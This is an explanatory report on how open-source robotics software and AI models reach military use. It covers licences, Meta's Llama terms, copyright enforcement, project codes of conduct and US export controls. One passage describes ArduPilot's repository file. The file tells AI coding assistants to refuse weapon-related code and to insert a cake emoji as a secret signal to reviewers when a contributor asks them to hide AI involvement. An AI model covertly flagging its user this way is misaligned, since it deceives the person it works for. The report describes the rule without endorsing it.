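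Righetti and Boulanin's examples, an open-source surgical robot and drone flight-control software, show how the scoring might work. The scores here are illustrative and not theirs. Misusing a surgical robot takes specialised equipment and access to a patient, so its likelihood is 1. The robot could kill, but only one person at a time, which suggests a severity of 2. Multiplied, these give a score of 2, or low risk. Flight-control software is mature, well documented and free to download, and people have already used it in weapons, so its likelihood is 3. Its severity is also 3, because a drone can do harm repeatedly and over a wide area. This gives a score of 9, or high risk.

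Small changes in judgement move both examples into the disputed bands. An assessor who gave any death the highest severity would score the surgical robot at 3. Another might give the autopilot a severity of 2 because a small drone carries little explosive, and this would lower the autopilot's score to 6.

The matrix also measures total risk rather than marginal risk, the risk the release adds. To estimate marginal risk, an assessor would have to score the situation twice, with and without the release. If armed groups can already attack with consumer drones, the likelihood might be 3 both times, a difference of zero. The release could still add risk, because a three-step scale cannot show a rise from ten attacks to twelve. The matrix is better for identifying projects that need a closer look than for deciding whether to publish them.

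### How experts rate the danger

Boulanin and colleagues asked experts from government, universities, civil society and industry to rate, from 0 to 5, how concerned they were about the misuse of AI. They also asked whether generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, had introduced new threats ("game-changing") or mainly expanded or altered existing ones. The averages below are calculated from the published counts.

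| Area | Average concern | Ratings of 4 or 5 | Called generative AI game-changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political manipulation and surveillance | 4.9 | 14 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Cyberattacks | 4.4 | 12 of 15 | 9 of 14 |
| Physical attacks | 3.7 | 10 of 14 | 3 of 11 |

The experts worried least about physical attacks, including drone attacks, although most were still quite concerned. Only three of the eleven who answered the second question thought generative AI had introduced new physical threats. This fits the view that software mostly adds to existing dangers. However, the group was small, neither question was about open release, and most armed drones run autopilots and narrow vision programs, not generative AI. Boulanin and colleagues warn that such ratings are affected by what experts are familiar with. AI specialists tend to stress what a model newly makes possible, while specialists in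 a particular threat compare the model with earlier technologies.

### The case for openness

Marginal risk alone, whether low or high, is not enough to decide whether to release something. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover how to weigh the benefits of release against the risks, or what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed.

Open robotics has many civilian users, from surveyors to university laboratories. Righetti and Boulanin believe that indiscriminately closing research would do serious damage. Hospitals and other organisations with confidential data can also run open-weight models without sending anything to the developer. Nobody has measured these benefits and the military risks on a common scale, so comparing them remains a matter of judgement.

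Openness gives armed forces independence from suppliers. Dahlgren argues that if a weapon's software contains a closed model, only the model's developer can readily retrain it when conditions change. Rival companies can compete to retrain an open-weight model. The US Army already pays for this independence in hardware. When it chose a new assault aircraft in a programme worth nearly $70 billion, it rejected a bid $3.6 billion lower than the winner's because the bidder had not fully met its requirements for an open design. The winning company gave the Army the technical data needed for maintenance.

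The example shows that access is worth a lot to a military buyer, but the Army obtained it by contract, without publishing the aircraft's design. A small state has less bargaining power and may not be able to get such terms from a foreign supplier. For Ukraine, free software that no company can withdraw was a more realistic way to gain independence from suppliers.

Outside scrutiny is another benefit. More people can look for faults in public code, and Dahlgren expects the same to be true of public weights. This helps only if people do look, and Righetti and Boulanin cite a survey in which most users of ROS admitted that they did not invest enough in cybersecurity. Openness also invites contributions from people with bad intentions. Righetti and Boulanin mention XZ Utils, a program distributed with Linux, into which unknown actors tried to insert a backdoor. An enemy can also study public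 code for weaknesses.

Restricting access could also create dangers. Boulanin and colleagues warn that countries that feel they are falling behind in AI might turn to trade measures or destabilising weapons instead. They consider this as plausible as the concern that openness would strengthen military and malicious actors.

### American restrictions and Chinese open-weight models

GovAI warns that as long as American companies withhold their weights, the best models available for American drones may be Chinese open-weight ones, which could bring unacceptable vulnerabilities. The companies may be unwilling to let anyone deploy their models in a combat zone, where an enemy could steal the weights. Their safeguards also make it harder for drone developers to use the models to write military software.

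The argument depends on American companies keeping their current practices and Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models. It also supports narrower measures than open release. GovAI proposes that companies provide compact models for the military and less restricted coding tools for vetted defence firms, neither of which would put weights on the internet. GovAI also acknowledges valid safety concerns about speeding up autonomous drone development.

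Chinese releases weaken the case for keeping a comparable American model closed. An armed group or hostile state that can already download a capable Chinese model gains little from an American one of similar quality. This reasoning does not apply to a model that is clearly better than anything already public.

### Cheap access and releases that cannot be recalled

Armed groups can get openly released software as cheaply as anyone else. A government can supply weapons to Ukraine and withhold them from the Islamic State, but the maintainers of a public repository do not choose who gets their code. They do not know who downloads it and cannot see how people use it afterwards.

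Developers also cannot recall software or a model once they have released it openly. They can remove it from their website and ask others to do the same, but existing copies keep working and people can pass them on directly. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first Llama model, whose weights spread in March 2023 despite the company's restrictions on who could have them. The provider of a closed service, by contrast, can block a user after discovering abuse. Ukraine benefits from the permanence of open release because no supplier can cut off its access to ArduPilot, but a developer cannot guarantee such access to one country while denying it to another.

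Permanence also makes marginal risk harder to assess, because each release raises the baseline for judging later ones. If ten projects each publish a modest improvement in navigation, perception or control, each may pass a marginal-risk test because it adds little to what is already available. Together, though, they may give an armed group something it could not have built itself. An assessor can partly correct for this by considering all the available tools together, but no single project controls them all. Uncertainty about future uses is therefore a stronger reason for caution before publication than after it, when restrictions mostly burden people who would have respected them anyway.

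## Why open licences and project rules do not stop military use

People need a licence to copy or change a developer's code, but the common open-source licences do not forbid military use, and the standard definition of open source does not allow them to. Some developers who object to weapons work have written licences that forbid military use, but they would have trouble enforcing them against a company, and more trouble against a state.

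### What the common licences allow and require

Copyright gives a program's author the exclusive right to copy, modify and distribute it. A licence gives other people permission to do these things, usually on conditions. The licences that matter most in robotics set few conditions that would hinder an arms manufacturer.

| Licence | What anyone may do | What they must do in return |
|---|---|---|
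| MIT | Use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the software | Keep the copyright notice and licence text in every copy |
| BSD 3-Clause | Use and distribute the software, modified or not | Reproduce the notice, conditions and disclaimer, and not use the authors' names to promote a product without permission |
| Apache 2.0 | The same, and also use patents that contributors hold on what they contributed | Include the licence and notices and mark modified files; anyone who sues over patents in the software loses the patent permission |
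| GPL, version 3 | Run and privately modify the software without conditions, and distribute it | Provide the source code of any distributed version, under the same licence |

A missile manufacturer could comply with the MIT licence by including the copyright notice and licence text in its documentation. The three-clause BSD licence also protects the authors' reputations slightly, because the manufacturer would need permission to use their names in advertising.

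The GPL is stricter, but its main conditions apply only when someone distributes the software. An army that modifies ArduPilot in its own workshops and does not pass the drones on to anyone else can keep its changes secret. A company that sells such drones can give the source code to its customer alone, and an army that bought them would have good reason not to publish it.

### Why open source rules out a ban

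The standard definition of open source is *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), published by the non-profit Open Source Initiative. Criterion 6 forbids licences from restricting use in "a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research, so a licence that bans military use does not qualify. Criterion 5 forbids discrimination against any person or group, so a licence that excludes only one country's army does not qualify either.

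According to its official rationale, criterion 6 was mainly meant to stop licence clauses that would keep companies from using open source commercially. The rationale does not mention war, but the criterion is worded broadly enough to protect military use too.

The free-software movement, which is older than the Open Source Initiative and emphasises users' rights more, does make such an argument. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, its founder, Richard Stallman, defends "freedom 0", the freedom to run a program for any purpose. He would reject a "no military use" clause because he condemns wars of aggression but not fighting back. He has also supported efforts to persuade armies to adopt free software, because they can check it for back doors.

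Stallman's most practical objection is that restrictions would accumulate. A computer system contains hundreds of components, and each author could ban something different. The turbine inspector might depend on one library that excludes military customers, another that excludes energy companies and a third that excludes surveillance. Before photographing a turbine that supplies a naval base, the inspector would have to check all these restrictions. Stallman expects most people in this position to switch to proprietary software.

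Restrictions can also last longer than the reason for them. The University of California, Berkeley, once barred the South African police from using an electronic design program. After apartheid ended, people who had received the program on those terms still had to attach the ban to their own versions.

Stallman also thinks it is wrong for developers to control how people use their programs. He compares a restricted program to a pen sold with conditions on what its owner may write, and accepts that someone might use the pen to order torture. The comparison works well for a text editor but is less convincing for software that keeps a moving vehicle in a camera's view, because that software has far fewer uses.

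He does leave developers one kind of control, which is to decide what functions to write. That is difficult in robotics. In the ArduPilot forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, one user says they have always cringed at the project's support for dropping flour or fruit from aircraft, because the same function could drop something destructive. A project member replied that ArduPilot fully supports search-and-rescue equipment and that the difference between such equipment and weapons can be small. Leaving out every function with a military use would therefore also remove functions that rescue teams need.

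### Attempts to add a ban

In 2006 GPU, a small project that linked personal computers into a shared supercomputer, added a clause based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics to its copy of the GPL. The clause barred anyone from modifying or running the program "to harm any human being", or to let a person come to harm through inaction. Tiziano Mengotti, one of the two lead developers, told Linux.com reporter Gasperson that he wanted to prevent military use because open-source operating systems could steer warplanes and rockets.

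The clause does not mention armies, and it covers much more than Mengotti intended. Boing Boing's *Adding Asimov's First Law to the GPL* (2006) gives the example of a pacemaker manufacturer, which would be in breach if a software bug made the device fail. An air-defence unit might even use the ban on harmful inaction to justify firing, by arguing that people would come to harm if it did not.

Mengotti responded to accusations of idealism by pointing to amateur radio, whose operators nearly all obey a rule against commercial use. But radio amateurs need a government licence to transmit, which the authorities can take away, whereas nobody supervises the people who run a downloaded program.

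His co-developer, Rene Tegel, sympathised with the ban but was not sure that it belonged in a licence. He was Dutch and appreciated that an allied army had freed his country from the Nazis. Russ Nelson, a pacifist and a founding board member of the Open Source Initiative, thought that people with strong feelings about war sometimes take steps they know won't work, to make clear that they will not directly support it. The best defence of the clause may be that it put the developers' refusal on record, whether or not it prevented any military use.

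GPU's developers acknowledged that they had broken criterion 6. They had also made their program hard to combine with other people's GPL code, because the GPL does not let distributors add restrictions. Version 3 of the GPL, released the following year, lets anyone who receives a program with an added restriction remove it. The ArduPilot project would need the agreement of everyone whose code remained in it to impose a binding ban on military use, and thousands of people have contributed.

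Roboticists have shown some interest in a non-military licence. In 2007, a developer asked the Open Source Initiative's mailing list for a way to keep the military industry from using a cognitive framework that robots already used (gilemon, 2007, *non-military use license*). The developer's partners were worried about misuse and knew of the GPU case. In 2016, a programmer published a rough draft of such a licence, intended for projects such as mobile robots (brean, 2016, *Non-Military Open Source License*). The draft has received 13 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and was last changed in January 2021.

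The programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke wrote the Hippocratic License in 2019. Its first version combined the MIT terms with a ban on uses that knowingly harm people in violation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A state could claim that lawful self-defence complies with this ban. The third version lets developers add modules, one of which excludes military activities.

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) attach a list of forbidden uses to a model. As with a copyleft licence, anyone who passes on the model or an adapted version has to pass on the same terms, including the list. The developer decides what the list contains. The image generator Stable Diffusion was released in 2022 under one of these licences. Its forbidden uses included defamation and automated predictions about who will commit crimes, but not military use as such.

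### Llama's terms and Meta's exception

The most prominent ban on military use was Meta's. Its *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits using the model for "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and for developing weapons. Meta repeated the ban for Llama 3 and in the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which also prohibits removing the model's safety measures. The list that bans military use also covers transport technologies and heavy machinery where people could be hurt, so a company would have reason to seek legal advice before using Llama 4 to direct civilian delivery drones.

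In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that Llama would be available to them. Scale AI, one of the contractors, was adapting it for tasks such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg argued that a worldwide standard for open models would emerge with or without the United States, and that an American one would serve the country's economy and security. He left it to governments to use the models ethically and within international law. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* reports that Meta offered similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

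The ban stayed in the public terms and was still in the Llama 4 policy the following year. Meta could keep it there while exempting some users because a copyright owner can give one user permissions that it refuses to others. A use-restricted licence controlled by a single company is therefore a poor guarantee that a model will stay out of war, since the company can decide which militaries may use the model and later change that decision.

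Researchers used Llama to build ChatBIT for Chinese military purposes despite Meta's ban on military use. American contractors seem to have taken the ban seriously enough for Meta to announce an exception for them. If so, the ban had the most effect on companies with legal departments and business in the United States, and the least on the Chinese military, which worried the US government most. Two cases are not much evidence, but this is what one would expect of a rule that Meta has to enforce through the courts.

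Meta also has few ways to find out about violations, since Llama runs on other people's computers. The Llama 4 policy gives an email address for reporting them. In 2023, Stanford University researchers catalogued the policies of ten leading AI developers. All ten published rules on use, but Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only three disclosed how they enforced them.

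In August 2026 Meta dropped the ban for a new model, Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". The new licence is simpler, but it also lets any army adapt the model for any purpose without asking Meta.

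Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay on the day of the release. In it, he warned against letting a few companies or governments control advanced AI and proposed ways to keep the United States ahead of China (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). The two aims conflict here because the Apache licence gives a Chinese military laboratory the same permission as an American one.

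Two months later Meta published the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open. According to *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026), the company gave the model extra safety training and judged it to be within the limits of its internal risk framework. Neither precaution depends on anyone obeying a licence.

### Enforcing a ban, step by step

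Suppose a university group uses the MIT licence to release version 1 of a program that helps drones navigate without satellite signals. The group then recognises its program in a video from a war, so it releases version 2 on terms that let anyone copy and distribute it provided they do not put it in a weapon. A year later, an American company builds version 2 into attack drones for the US armed forces.

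The group first has to find out that the drones use its program, which is difficult because it does not know who downloaded the program and cannot buy one of the drones. Outsiders learn about the software in such drones mostly from wreckage, exhibitions and interviews, which often leave its origin unclear. If the company encrypts its software, even a captured drone may reveal very little.

If the group becomes suspicious, it has to prove copying. Similar navigation in a drone is not proof, because engineers solving the same problem often arrive at similar methods. Better evidence would be the group's own error messages or one of its own bugs. But the company ships the program as machine code, and the conversion from source code removes many of these traces. A court could order the company to hand over its source code, but the group would first need a plausible case, and the government might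 object that the code is secret.

The company could also reply that it started from version 1. New terms do not bind people who took the older release under the old ones. Apache 2.0 and version 3 of the GPL are expressly irrevocable for users who keep to their conditions. The MIT and BSD licences do not mention revocation, so the point is open to argument, but a court would probably hesitate to withdraw a permission on which so many people had relied. The group would have to show that the drone contains something that appeared only in version 2. On the day of the change, version 2 contains almost nothing new, so the ban has little effect until the program improves.

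A careful company would avoid the dispute by rewriting the program. Copyright protects code as written, not the method behind it, so the company's engineers could read the group's published papers and write their own version. AI coding assistants have made that easier.

Suppose the company did none of this and plainly copied version 2. The group would then have to choose a legal claim. The leading American decision on that question is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. Robert Jacobsen's open-source project offered free software for programming the chips in model locomotives, under the Artistic License. A company run by Matthew Katzer admitted copying parts of it into a commercial product. The company had left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of its changes.

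Katzer argued that these requirements were covenants, or contractual promises, and did not limit the permission to copy. The distinction affected the remedy Jacobsen could seek. A court can issue an injunction ordering a copyright infringer to stop, whereas someone who breaks a contractual promise usually owes money for the loss. Both sides conceded that there might be no way to calculate the loss on a program that Jacobsen gave away. The trial court agreed with Katzer, partly because it considered the licence "intentionally broad" (Stanford CIS, 2008).

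The appeals court disagreed. The licence allowed people to modify and distribute the program "provided that" they met its terms, and under California law those words normally create a condition. A person who ignores a condition acts outside the licence and infringes copyright. The judges sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider an injunction, so Jacobsen did not yet have one. LWN's *Federal Circuit Says Open Source License Conditions are Enforceable as Copyright Condition* (2008) pointed out that the GPL uses the same two words. The BSD licence uses them too.

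The university group also wrote "provided that", but its case is weaker than Jacobsen's. His conditions governed how people modified and distributed the program, which are acts that copyright reserves to the author, whereas a weapons ban governs how people use it. The Jacobsen court had applied Ninth Circuit law, and in 2010 the Ninth Circuit held in *MDY v. Blizzard* that breaking a licence condition infringes copyright only if the breach is connected to one of the author's exclusive rights. The group could argue that the company copied the program into every drone and delivered it to a customer, and that the licence allowed neither copying nor distribution for weapons. A court might accept this, but a claim against a unit that only flies the drones would be much harder to bring.

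The court in Jacobsen also stressed that the conditions had an economic purpose. The required credit and record of changes led new users back to the project, and some of them improved it. A weapons ban protects the authors' consciences, and the judges noted that American copyright law protects authors' economic rights more than their personal ones. Stallman thinks restrictions on use stretch copyright dangerously, and asks whether readers would like books to come with conditions on how they may use the information inside.

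If the group had published a trained model instead of a program, it might not have had a copyright to enforce. Copyright protects human authorship, but a model's weights are numbers that an automatic process calculates, so lawyers disagree on whether copyright covers them. Without copyright, the group would have to rely on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. An engineer who got the weights from a colleague's hard drive may never have seen the terms.

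The last obstacle to enforcing a licence arises when the customer is the U.S. government. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498(b), reprinted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Law of the United States*, an owner whose copyright the federal government infringes can only claim money from the United States, in the Court of Federal Claims. The rule also covers contractors who act for the government with its authorisation or consent. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 2* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, describes the result for such contractors as "outright dismissal in district court".

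The group therefore could not get an injunction against the American government or the company. The judges in Jacobsen had warned that without injunctions, conditions like these "might well be rendered meaningless". The group could get "reasonable and entire compensation", but because it charged nothing for the program, this might come to little more than the statutory minimum, normally $750 for each work. It could not recover anything for infringements more than three years before it sued, and it might take longer than that to discover them.

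Other armies would be no easier to sue. Section 1498 does not apply to claims that arise in a foreign country. The group could sue in the courts of the state whose army used the program, or sue elsewhere and argue that the state is not immune. Here it is hard to rebut Stallman's general point that states enforce licences, so a state that wants to ignore one usually can.

The group would have its best chance of winning a lawsuit against a private company that had carelessly copied recent code and sold the drones without the American government's backing. Such companies exist, and some would choose another program rather than risk being sued. A ban on military use can deter those companies, but the project would no longer be open source and would lose the contributors and users who reject restricted code.

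### ArduPilot's rules for developers and their AI assistants

A project can keep an open licence and still set rules for the people who work on it. The ArduPilot (2018) code of conduct requires members of its development team not to "knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization" of systems that use the autopilot. They must also try to understand the purpose of their work when there is reason to think a vehicle may become a weapon.

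Under ArduPilot's code of conduct, it is unacceptable for contributors to modify the software on purpose to support weapons, or to knowingly design, test or use weaponised vehicles that run it. Most of the code of conduct applies only within the project or when someone represents it, but the weapons rules apply all the time. A developer who fitted ArduPilot to attack drones in their spare time would therefore break them, even if the work was done under another company's name. Maintainers can reject the developer's software contributions and ban the developer.

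Project rules do not bind anyone outside the project. The Ukrainian security service did not need to join the development team to use ArduPilot in Operation Spider's Web, and a ban from the forum would not have stopped the drones from flying. The project member who answered the worried user on the forum acknowledged that the team could refuse to support or advertise weapons but could "unfortunately" do little else.

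One user in that discussion did not want the team to do more. The user described drones running ArduPilot that were defending civilians against terrorist attacks, and argued that people have a right to freedom and sovereignty. The code of conduct makes no exception for defence, so a Ukrainian volunteer on the development team would have to choose between the project and helping the army with its drones.

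By 2026 ArduPilot had extended its rules to AI coding assistants. A file in its code repository contains instructions for tools such as ChatGPT and Claude never to generate code that supports weaponisation. The project also requires assistants to refuse to help with any contribution that would violate its code of conduct. Contributors must disclose any use of AI. If a contributor asks the assistant to hide it, the assistant is supposed to add a cake emoji to the description of the change as a secret signal to the reviewer.

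Coding assistants commonly read files of this kind before they start work in a repository, so the instructions may reach a user who has never opened the code of conduct. An assistant that follows them might refuse a request that a human stranger would have fulfilled without asking questions. But the file is downloaded with the rest of the code, so a drone manufacturer can delete it from its own copy before starting the assistant. The manufacturer can also describe the task without mentioning weapons. Whether the assistant then refuses depends on how its developer trained it. The instructions are more useful for their main purpose, keeping unwanted contributions out of the official version.

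An army that found ArduPilot's volunteers unhelpful could switch to PX4, a comparable autopilot whose developers welcome defence users, and pay a company such as Auterion for help.

### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Unitree and Open Robotics published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They promised not to weaponise their advanced mobile robots or the software that enables them, not to support others in doing so, and to review their customers' plans where possible. They also asked lawmakers to act.

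Open Robotics writes in its statement on the letter, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, that its projects' permissive licences make it "difficult, if not impossible" to limit their use in weapons. It does control its own expertise and labour, and says it will not directly assist anyone building armed systems, which it describes as its policy since it began. It also encourages ROS users to press their own lawmakers for rules, which suggests that it did not expect the pledge to be enough.

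Whether Clearpath kept its promise depends on what counts as supporting weaponisation. *We need to talk about ROSM, RTK, WMI, GVSC, Weaponization* argues that the company had already broken it, because the US Army's ground-vehicle programme used its Husky and Warthog robots to develop software for robotic combat vehicles. On this view, a company supports weaponisation if it sells a test platform to people who are known to be developing weapons. Under Open Robotics' narrower wording, only direct help would count, even though software improved through tests on an unarmed Husky may later run on an armed vehicle.

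The letter's wording weakens the charge of hypocrisy. Its signatories stated that they did not object to existing technologies that nations use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. So they had promised only to keep weapons off a particular class of machine, not to avoid military customers. This also makes the pledge much narrower than its title suggests.

The same critic complains of a double standard because members of the ROS community objected when he mounted a toy gun that fires gel pellets on his own Unitree robot dog, while some of them contributed to ROS-M. The complaint is partly fair. The toy is easier to see and dislike than a software package that passes through several contractors.

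The pledge has not kept weapons off the signatories' robots. In May 2024, during a joint exercise in Cambodia, Chinese troops showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back that appeared to be a Unitree model. This does not prove that Unitree broke the pledge, since anyone can buy one of its robots and add a weapon without telling the company. A maker's promise covers only its own conduct, so controlling what happens after the sale would require checks on buyers or robots that stop working when someone modifies them.

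### Refusing sales and withholding help

A company that sells hardware has more control than a software project because it can refuse an order. Holybro, for example, makes flight controllers to the open Pixhawk designs. Its *Code of Conduct* rules out selling them for weapons, for systems that guide missiles or bombs, or for military drones of any kind, including unarmed reconnaissance drones. The company also refuses customers in Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea and several other embargoed places, and makes buyers acknowledge these restrictions before they pay.

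An acknowledgement deters honest buyers and gives the company grounds to cut off dishonest ones it catches. A buyer who lies or goes through a reseller still gets the board. Because the Pixhawk designs are open, another factory can also build a compatible board and sell it to anyone. The policy will probably hinder a manufacturer that needs tens of thousands of boards more than an armed group that needs twenty, because large orders attract attention.

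Developers can also make military use harder by withholding their labour. If ArduPilot will not accept a manufacturer's weapon-related changes, the manufacturer has to maintain them itself. With each new ArduPilot release, it must either fit its changes into the new version and test the result, or do without the improvements. The Pentagon had to hire contractors to move its robot software to ROS 2, which gives an idea of the work involved. A large defence ministry can afford that. A small group that relies on forum volunteers to diagnose flight problems would be hurt more by losing their help, but it could keep that help by hiding what the aircraft is for.

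The rules can help individual developers even when they do not prevent military use. A programmer whose company has signed the pledge can cite it when refusing a weapons project. A volunteer can contribute to ArduPilot knowing that the project will not ask for help with a bomb release, although someone else may build one from the same code. However, the rules apply to all armies, so ArduPilot's volunteers must refuse to help Ukraine as well as Russia, and Russia has more engineers to do the work without them.

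## Export controls and the exemption for published software

Governments use export controls to keep sensitive technology from rivals and armed groups. Unlike a software licence, which works only if a developer is willing and able to sue, an export control is public law, and breaking one deliberately can be a crime. But the main export control systems exempt most software that anyone can download, so autopilot code on a public website can cross borders without the permit that a private sale of similar code might need.

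### How an export control works

The United States has two main sets of export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover dual-use items. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (the "arms regulations"), whose US Munitions List covers weapons and closely related items. Both apply to software and technical know-how as well as hardware, and sending a file abroad can count as an export.

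An exporter first checks whether the item is on a control list. For civilian drones, the relevant EAR entry is 9A012, which BIS revised in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). It covers drones designed to fly beyond the operator's sight that can stay in the air for a certain time. The turbine inspector's drone would meet the criteria if it could fly for 45 minutes and cope with gusts of 46.3 kilometres an hour.

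The exporter next checks whether the destination requires a licence. Each entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and a chart shows which destinations require a licence for each reason. Before the revision, the inspection drone's manufacturer could ship it without a licence only to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The manufacturer can now ship it without one to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their control lists. A drone that can fly for an hour or more still falls under the stricter rule, and one with a range of at least 300 kilometres is also subject to missile controls, whatever it carries.

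No list can name everything that might help a weapons programme, so catch-all rules require a licence for some unlisted items if the exporter knows they are intended for a prohibited use or user, or if the government has warned the exporter about the sale. A drone that can fly for only 20 minutes is not covered by entry 9A012, but its manufacturer may still need a licence to supply it to a foreign missile programme.

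### When software counts as published

The EAR's lists and most of its catch-all rules apply only to items that are "subject to the EAR". *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's continuously updated online copy of its regulations (eCFR), excludes published software from that category. Software counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. A developer who puts a navigation program on GitHub therefore does not have to find out whether a Russian arms manufacturer is downloading it. If the developer kept the program private and emailed it to that manufacturer, the export would be subject to the EAR and would almost certainly need a licence.

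The exemption also covers work intended for publication. A roboticist who intends to make an algorithm public once the paper is accepted can send it to a foreign co-author or journal editor before then.

The condition about passing software on gives developers an incentive to release sensitive programs to everyone, because that would involve less legal work than restricting access. If a cautious developer gave a program only to people whose identity it had checked, and forbade them to share it, the program would not count as published. The developer would then have to consider the export rules for every foreign recipient.

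Section 734.7 has two exceptions, neither of which mentions drones, robots or AI. The first keeps some published encryption software subject to the EAR until its developer meets certain conditions, which for unusual encryption methods include notifying the government. The second covers files for making certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, if someone posts them online ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool.

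### Public domain under the arms regulations

The EAR exemption does not apply to items on the Munitions List. Under Part 734 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, items that the State Department alone controls are not subject to the EAR, so a developer has to look for an exemption in the arms regulations.

The controls on technical data, which includes software directly related to a weapon, also have an exemption, but it is narrower. It covers information in the public domain, according to eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*. The definition of public domain, which CustomsMobile reproduces in its copy of the regulations, lists ways information can qualify, including through bookshops, libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. Posting on the internet is not listed, and public release in any other form qualifies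 only after the responsible government agency approves it.

The exemption also covers fundamental research at accredited American universities when researchers ordinarily publish the results. The research no longer qualifies if the university accepts limits on publication, or if the government funds the work and restricts who may see it.

Interpretations differ on whether posting information on a website puts it in the public domain. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* tells its researchers that it does if the website has no access controls. The State Department has taken a stricter view. In 2015 it proposed that a web posting would count only if the government had authorised it, which Export Law Blog mocked as showing little familiarity with the internet. The department never added that wording to the regulations, so the old list remains, but developers cannot safely rely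 on the university's reading.

### Posting swarm code, then advising a drone maker

Suppose an American university laboratory writes software that lets a dozen drones search a forest for a lost hiker. Without a pilot's input, the drones avoid each other, spread out in formation and rearrange themselves when one fails or the wind changes. The laboratory posts the code under the MIT licence. A few months later, a Polish company that makes armed drones asks the laboratory for help running the software on its aircraft.

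The laboratory first has to work out which rules apply to the code. Category VIII(h)(12) of the Munitions List (eCFR text, July 2026) covers drone flight-control and vehicle-management systems "with swarming capability". Drones have this capability if they interact without human input to avoid collisions, fly in formation and adapt in real time to changes in the "operational/threat environment". If the drones are armed, coordinating their targeting also counts.

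The search drones seem to fit this description, although they carry only cameras. Many entries on the list cover only items "specially designed" for military equipment, a term that excludes software its developers can show they wrote for general purposes. The swarming entry does not contain those words, so the laboratory cannot rely on having written the code to find hikers. It could still argue that its code is not a complete flight-control system, but the next paragraph of the category also covers technical data directly related to such systems, and technical data can include software. The laboratory could ask the State Department for a formal ruling on which regulations apply.

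If the code is not on the Munitions List, the laboratory can post it, and the EAR exemption applies. If the code is on the list, the laboratory can probably still post it as fundamental research, provided it has not accepted restrictions on publication. A company that wrote the same code could not publish it as fundamental research and, on a strict reading, would need government approval before release.

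An American who helps the Polish company install the swarm software on its drones needs the State Department's approval first. The arms regulations separately control a "defense service", which under eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service* includes helping foreign persons with the design, development, modification or use of a defence article. The Munitions List covers foreign-made weapons too, so the rule applies even though the drones are Polish.

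The laboratory needs that approval even if all the information it uses to help the company is in the public domain, according to Lexaris' *22 CFR Part 124*, a copy of the relevant rules. The laboratory would have to submit a proposed agreement that describes the weapon, the assistance, the countries involved and how long the work will last. The agreement cannot take effect until the department approves it in writing. An exemption for NATO countries would not help, because it covers only maintenance of American-made equipment and excludes source code and improvements in performance.

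| What the laboratory does | If the code is outside the Munitions List | If the code is on the Munitions List |
|---|---|---|
| A university posts the code | No approval needed | Probably none, if the work is fundamental research |
| A company posts the code | No approval needed | Approval needed, on a strict reading |
| Either one helps put it on foreign armed drones | Approval needed | Approval needed |

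The bottom row is the same in both columns because the control on helping a foreign company depends on what that company is building. This makes the rule useful for open software, because the government only has to decide whether an American is helping someone build a weapon, not whether a general-purpose program is one.

It is less clear how the rule applies to an ordinary open-source project. If the Polish company reports a fault on a public forum and the laboratory posts a correction for everyone, the correction improves the software both for hikers and for use in weapons. The definition of a defence service leaves unclear whether this counts as assistance to the company. It also contains no reference to what the helper knows, which should worry a volunteer who answers technical questions from strangers. A contract and a series of private calls would be a much clearer case.

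### Help for military users outside the arms regulations

The EAR also restrict some kinds of help with items that are not on the Munitions List. Under eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, Americans need a licence to support missile development in certain countries, and "missiles" in these regulations include some long-range drones. They also need one to support military-intelligence users in countries including China and Russia. Support includes any contract, service or job that the person knows may assist them.

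Under section 744.6, an American engineer who took a job adapting PX4 for a Russian military-intelligence unit would need a licence, although anyone in the unit could download PX4 without one. BIS's default is to refuse such applications. The section's exclusion for published software applies only to its rules on chip manufacturing.

The restriction does not cover foreign armed forces in general. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending it to people who help foreign military users or work on military production. The regulations did not include this proposal as of August 13, 2026. The arms regulations fill some of the gap by treating military training of foreign forces, including military advice, as a defence service. An engineer who helps an army's supply branch with delivery drones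 might be outside both sets of rules, depending on the country and the drones.

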